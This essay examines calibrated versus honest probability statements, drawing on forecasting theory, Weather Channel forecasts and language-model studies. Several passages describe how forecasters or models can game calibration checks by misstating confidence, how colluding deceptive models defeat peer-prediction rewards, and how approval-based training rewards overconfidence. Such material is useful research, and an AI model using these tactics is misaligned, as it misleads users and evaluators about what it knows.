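*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures contradictions in a model's probabilities by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at them. In one case, a model gave two neighboring ranges of a stock's return probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, which add up to 78.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each of the two ranges and sells a third of a unit on the combined range gains 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does.

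Across 15 models, this guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But more capable models may do better on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that training a model to be consistent would make it more accurate.

A model can easily give consistent probabilities without any information about the outcome. One that gives "rain" 70% and "no rain" 30% every day passes the consistency test, even in a desert. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a model that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which also passes. Kato therefore treats a minimum error of zero as "not refuted", not as proof of calibration. Even *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, says that calibration needs an outside source to establish which answers are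 correct.

### Peer prediction

Economists have designed payments that encourage honesty when nobody can verify the answers. In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of doctors say a treatment works, but every doctor predicted 25%. A doctor who said yes then earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and one who said no earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

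The scheme relies on the idea that people who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do. Each person should therefore expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts, even if it is a minority view.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts a related method, peer prediction, to language models. A model earns a reward if its answer helps an "expert" model predict another model's answer. If reading the first model's answer raises the probability the expert gives to the second model's answer from 20% to 50%, the first model's reward is ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. A well-informed answer should help predict both the other models' correct answers and their mistakes. If all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, and the others are honest, no model can gain by lying.

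Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. They used the known answers to the 37,079 questions only to measure accuracy. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly.

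Peer prediction did much worse in some fields and groups. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. The guarantee of honesty assumes that the other participants are honest, so it does not protect against a group that deceives together.

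The experiment also tested whether answers were true, not whether stated confidence was calibrated. The method rewards the expert's probabilities with a logarithmic score, but those are probabilities of what another model will output.

### Why shared errors defeat agreement

Agreement is informative when respondents make their mistakes independently. The table shows how often their unanimous answer is right if each is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions.

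| Respondents | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 70% |
| 3 | 93% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% |

If the respondents always make the same errors, asking five of them gives the developer no more information than asking one. The developer cannot detect this from the answers alone, because the respondents would agree every time whether they were all right or all wrong.

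A model's repeated answers come from the same training, so a misconception learned in training can affect all of them. Different companies' models may also share errors, since they learn from much of the same text. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14. Chance would have produced about five matches. The sample is small and some of the answer keys may be wrong, but faulty keys could explain results like this only if they were common.

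The runs in a weather ensemble agree too closely for the same reason, but weather services can correct the spread because they later learn the actual temperature. A developer who has only the models' answers can't make a comparable correction.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

The remaining option is to train a model's confidence on questions with known answers and rely on it for questions nobody can grade. But the overall level of confidence carries over poorly even between checkable tasks, and developers can't correct it without graded answers.

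A developer could test this hope by withholding known answers. It could train a model to state its confidence on math and trivia questions, treat medical questions as if nobody could check them, and compare the model's stated confidence with the medical answers only at the end. Qiu and colleagues withheld known answers in this way, but they were testing truthfulness. There appears to be no published test of whether trained confidence carries over to long reports, research claims or advice. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether it carries over from one short-answer task to another.

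Even a successful test of this kind would leave some doubt, because questions with known answers are unusual in that people have already settled them, and the model may have read the discussion. A harder test uses questions that people settle only after the model has stated its confidence. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was tested this way on open conjectures and was badly overconfident. But the model chose the problems itself, and the test couldn't show how training on checkable questions had shaped its confidence. Researchers could repeat the test on a model before and after training it with a scoring rule. For long reports, experts could check a random sample of claims.

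A model's confidence in a value judgment can't be scored, because there is no hidden answer to check it against. The model can still be calibrated about related facts that can be observed. For example, a survey can check its claim that 80% of cardiologists would recommend an operation, but not its claim that there is an 80% chance the operation is the right choice for a patient who values independence over a longer life.

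## Whether a calibrated number is an honest one

Even when every outcome is known, a calibrated record doesn't prove that a forecaster was honest. Honest confidence means stating the probability that one's own information supports. A forecaster who gives the base rate of 23% every day of the year may have a perfect reliability diagram, but he is withholding what he knows on any day when he has seen a storm on the radar.

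An honest forecaster can also be badly calibrated. A doctor who moves to a town where pneumonia is rarer may sincerely overestimate patients' risk of it for months. Calibration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

### Calibration from the forecaster's own point of view

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated. A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no set of bets is certain to lose them money. In Dawid's setup, the forecaster gives a probability each day for the next day's outcome, and someone else decides, before that outcome is known, whether to include the day in a test. A coherent forecaster must be certain that, if the test goes on forever, the average stated probability and the observed frequency on the included days will converge.

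A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%, and says so, expects an average error of zero. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, the outcome exceeds the forecast by 0.3 with probability 0.7 and falls short by 0.7 with probability 0.3, and these cancel. The same holds every day, whatever has happened before, so the errors should average to about zero over any large, fairly chosen set of days.

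Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's high temperature, and the actual high is above it on 80 of 100 days. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more such days is less than one in a billion. Yet this certainty requires a coherent forecaster to put the result down to luck, because each new median should already reflect earlier errors. Dawid found this unacceptable and concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system and correct them when they fail, even though doing so is incoherent. Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, replied that coherence requires very little. Even someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

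The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld drew a harsher conclusion in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). He argued that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one forecaster's opinions to another's, because all coherent forecasters are sure they will be calibrated in the long run. He also found that scoring people on short-run calibration tempts them to hide what they know.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 90% on five days and 10% on another five, and that the days are independent. The table shows the expected penalties for reporting those probabilities and for saying 50% every day.

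| Forecasts | Expected squared calibration error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on five days, 10% on five | 0.018 | 0.09 |
| 50% on all ten days | 0.009 | 0.25 |

Saying 50% halves the calibration error because the frequency varies less over ten days than over five. A forecaster judged only on calibration would therefore score better by withholding the information, whereas the Brier score strongly rewards sharing it.

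A forecaster can also improve a calibration record by saying something false. If it has rained on seven of the nine days given a 70% chance, forecasting 70% for a day that is sure to be dry brings the record to exactly seven out of ten.

### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra turned this kind of repair into a general result. They treated forecasting as a game against Nature, which may choose the weather to make the forecaster look bad. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make every forecast far off by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping every other day dry. But a forecaster who chooses partly at random can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as desired, without knowing anything about the weather.

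One proof first supposes that Nature must reveal its strategy before the forecaster makes any forecasts. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and state it, rounded, which would give good calibration. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a forecaster who may randomize can do equally well without seeing Nature's strategy.

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a procedure simple enough to carry out by hand. For each possible forecast, such as 40%, the forecaster tracks a surplus, which is the number of rainy days so far among the days given that forecast, minus the number the forecast implied. If any forecast has a surplus of zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise there must be two neighboring forecasts where the lower one has had more rainy days than it implied and the higher one fewer, and the forecaster picks between them at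 random.

Suppose the days forecast at 40% have a surplus of 3 rainy days and the days forecast at 50% have a shortfall of 6. The forecaster says 40% with probability two thirds and 50% with probability one third, so that the two errors balance when weighted by these probabilities. The table shows how the sum of the squared surpluses changes.

| Forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
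| 40% (chosen two thirds of the time) | +3.96 | −2.24 |
| 50% (chosen one third of the time) | −5.75 | +6.25 |
| Average | +0.72 | +0.59 |

Whatever the weather does, the sum rises only slightly on average. For calibration to stay poor, the sum would have to grow much faster, roughly with the square of the number of days. A refined version of the procedure guarantees a long-run average error of at most half the distance between neighboring forecasts, or 5 percentage points for forecasts in steps of 10 points. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster only corrects the past record.

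The guarantee can take a long time to apply. Hart (2022) showed that N³ periods are enough for a calibration error of at most 1/N. For daily forecasts, that is 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and 8,000 days, or about 22 years, for 5 points.

Nothing suggests that weather forecasters balance old errors this way. The Philadelphia forecasters did much better than the base rate, and balancing old errors doesn't show which days will be wet. A language model that answers each user separately also doesn't have the running record it would need. But rewarding a whole batch of answers for low expected calibration error would create the same incentive, because one misstated confidence could offset another.

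### Tests that demand more

One remedy is to check calibration on smaller groups of cases. Suppose it rains on 30% of days overall, on 60% of days after a wet day and on 17% of days after a dry one. A forecaster who always says 30% is calibrated over the whole year, but is 30 points too low on days after rain. Dawid's theorem suggests this test, since an honest, coherent forecaster expects to pass on every group chosen in advance. Dawid also thought that a forecaster who misstated probabilities to improve the record might pass on one grouping but couldn't be sure of passing on others.

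Checking calibration within smaller groups doesn't settle the matter in theory. Foster and Vohra's *Calibration* (2011) reviews later proofs that a randomizing forecaster can pass any list of such checks, even an infinite one that includes every check a computer program could carry out. Alvaro Sandroni proved a broader result about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of days. If such a test nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing about them can pass it too, provided he knows what the test is.

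These proofs show that a cheating strategy exists, but it may be too hard to compute. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known method does efficiently on ordinary computers. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed comparing forecasters, by checking each one's calibration separately for each prediction that a rival makes, much as Sangster's rain forecasts were sorted by the statistical guidance. An ignorant forecaster can't count on passing this test if the rival is well informed.

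A proper scoring rule is the more practical remedy because it also rewards resolution. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) therefore recommends testing expertise by the Brier score. It also shows that a user can fix poor calibration, without losing the forecaster's knowledge, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this removes the calibration penalty from the Brier score, even if the weather changes over time.

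The Brier score can rank two forecasters, but it can't show whether either is reporting everything they know. A score of 0.21 is the best possible if the chance of rain really is 70% every day, but it is poor if the forecaster could have told the wet days from the dry ones.

Calibration still has value for the person who uses the forecast. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that a forecaster who is calibrated by the usual squared-error measure is also calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, a class that excludes the logarithmic score. They also show that this is equivalent to a guarantee for people who act on the forecasts as if they were true probabilities. In the long run, these people would not have gained by reinterpreting the forecasts, for example by treating every 70% as 50%. The guarantee holds even if the forecaster withholds information that could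 have helped them make better decisions.

### Pressure from the audience

Weather forecasters have reasons to state probabilities that differ from what they believe, and no scoring rule takes those reasons into account. For about half of the 689 forecasters in Murphy and Winkler's 1972 survey, one reason was how they thought the public interpreted the probabilities.

The shifts went in both directions, so they can cancel out when an office pools its forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says 60% when he believes 50%, because he thinks people want a clearer answer. A colleague says 60% when she believes 70%, because she thinks people take high numbers as a promise. If the probabilities they believe are accurate and they do this equally often, it rains on 60% of those days. The office is then perfectly calibrated at 60%, even though neither forecaster reported what they believed.

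The survey relied on forecasters' own accounts, so it doesn't show how far they moved their numbers. Many may have moved them to help people understand the forecasts. Murphy and Winkler recommended explaining the forecasts to the public instead, starting with a free brochure.

Commercial forecasters depend on their audience more directly. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts from the channel's website for 42 places across the United States. When the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2%, and it rained 18.0% of the time. The excess from the 20% forecasts alone equals about four fifths of that difference.

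The usual explanation is that viewers forgive an unexpectedly dry day sooner than an unexpectedly wet one. Nate Silver popularized it in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), which reports that the channel acknowledged the bias was deliberate. This acknowledgment is direct evidence of a motive, but the motive doesn't explain the pattern of errors very well.

Suppose the forecasters acted as if a squared error counted w times as much on a wet day as on a dry one. Someone who believed the chance of rain was p would then do best by stating

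q = wp/(wp + 1 − p)

To turn 5.5% into 20%, w has to be about 4.3. But the same w would turn a true 40% into 74%, and a stated 70% would mean a true chance of only 35%. The channel's near-term forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, so the explanation works only if viewers' complaints matter mainly when the stated chance of rain is low. Even then, it is odd that the channel gave a 0% chance in a quarter of its same-day forecasts, since rain after a 0% forecast should annoy viewers most.

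Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's forecasters edited the probabilities indirectly. They changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the numbers to fit. The program counted any probability up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all of these as nearly equivalent. This would explain why the errors were concentrated at the low end. It might also explain why the same-day excess was larger from April to September (8.6 points, against 2.9 in the colder months), if forecasters added isolated storms more often in summer.

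The channel also avoided 50%, which viewers may see as indecisive. It did so most in forecasts that people rarely edited. Eight days ahead, the computer gave 50% in only 95 of 16,815 forecasts and 60% in 4,082. In same-day forecasts, which people did edit, 50% appeared 909 times. An odd pattern in the numbers is therefore weak evidence of a wish to please viewers. That wish and a faulty tool may both have contributed to the excess of rain in the forecasts, since a company has little reason to fix a tool whose errors don't bring complaints.

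### Training on human approval

Language models have a similar audience during training. Developers often collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. If people prefer confident wording, confidently worded answers will receive higher rewards.

Raters who miss errors make this worse. Suppose a rater gives c points to an answer that looks right, where c is its stated confidence, and takes away c points when they notice an error. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the rater catches a share d of errors, the expected reward is

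c × (1 − 2d(1 − p))

When raters catch half of all errors, the expected reward is c × p, where c is the model's stated confidence and p is its chance of being right. The model therefore earns the most by claiming 100% confidence, even in an answer with a 10% chance of being right. Catching every error doesn't solve the problem, because the reward is still linear in c, so the model earns the most by claiming either 100% or 0%.

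Adding a proper scoring rule helps only partly if the preference for confidence remains. Suppose the developer uses the RLCR reward, which combines correctness with a Brier penalty, and human approval adds 0.2c, where c is the model's stated confidence. If the model's chance of being right is p, it maximizes its reward by stating p + 0.1, so it says 80% when its chance is 70%.

Studies of preference data suggest that the bias is real. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to predict human preferences gave higher rewards to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of how good the answers were. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the people who supplied such preferences were biased against text expressing uncertainty. Developers may have changed how they collect and use ratings since 2024.

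### What the model could have said

Researchers can look inside a language model for information that its stated confidence leaves out, which they can't do with a weather forecaster. For example, when Damani and colleagues trained a model only for correctness, its stated confidence was near certainty for almost every answer, although its token probabilities partly separated right answers from wrong ones.

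A calibrated model can have the same gap. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, and 900 are right. A researcher splits all 1,000 into two equal groups using some signal inside the model, and finds that 98% are right in one group and 82% in the other.

| Internal signal | Answers | Stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 90% | 98% |
| Weak | 500 | 90% | 82% |
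| Together | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

The reliability diagram shows no error at 90%, but the model's internal activity contained information that the user didn't get. Stating 98% and 82% instead of 90% would lower the Brier score by 0.0064, so a scoring-rule reward favors using that information, though only weakly.

A gap between a model's internal signals and its stated confidence doesn't prove that the model is lying. Researchers usually find these signals by training a classifier on answers already marked right or wrong, and the classifier may combine pieces of information that the model never combines itself. A better test is to give the model a little training in reporting the signal on one subject. If it learns to do so and then reports the signal on other subjects too, the information was probably available to it before the training.

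### What people take the number to mean

An honest number can still mislead people who misunderstand what it refers to. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, found that people understood 30% well enough but were unsure what it was a 30% chance of, for example rain at one point or rain somewhere in the area. Forecasters disagreed about this too.

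A language model's "80% sure" can be equally unclear. If an answer contains five independent statements, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. A user who reads "95%" as applying to the whole answer will trust it too much, even if the figure referred to each statement separately and was accurate for each.

People also learn to correct for a source they know. Foster and Hart (2021) describe a large online retailer whose buyers had learned to order more than its poorly calibrated sales forecasts suggested. When the company switched to a more accurate and better-calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped correcting the forecasts. Users who have learned to discount a chatbot's confidence could make the same mistake with a better-calibrated version.

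The text around a number also affects how confident readers are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence helped people judge the answers more accurately. A calibrated "60%" after three confident paragraphs may therefore leave a reader far more than 60% sure.
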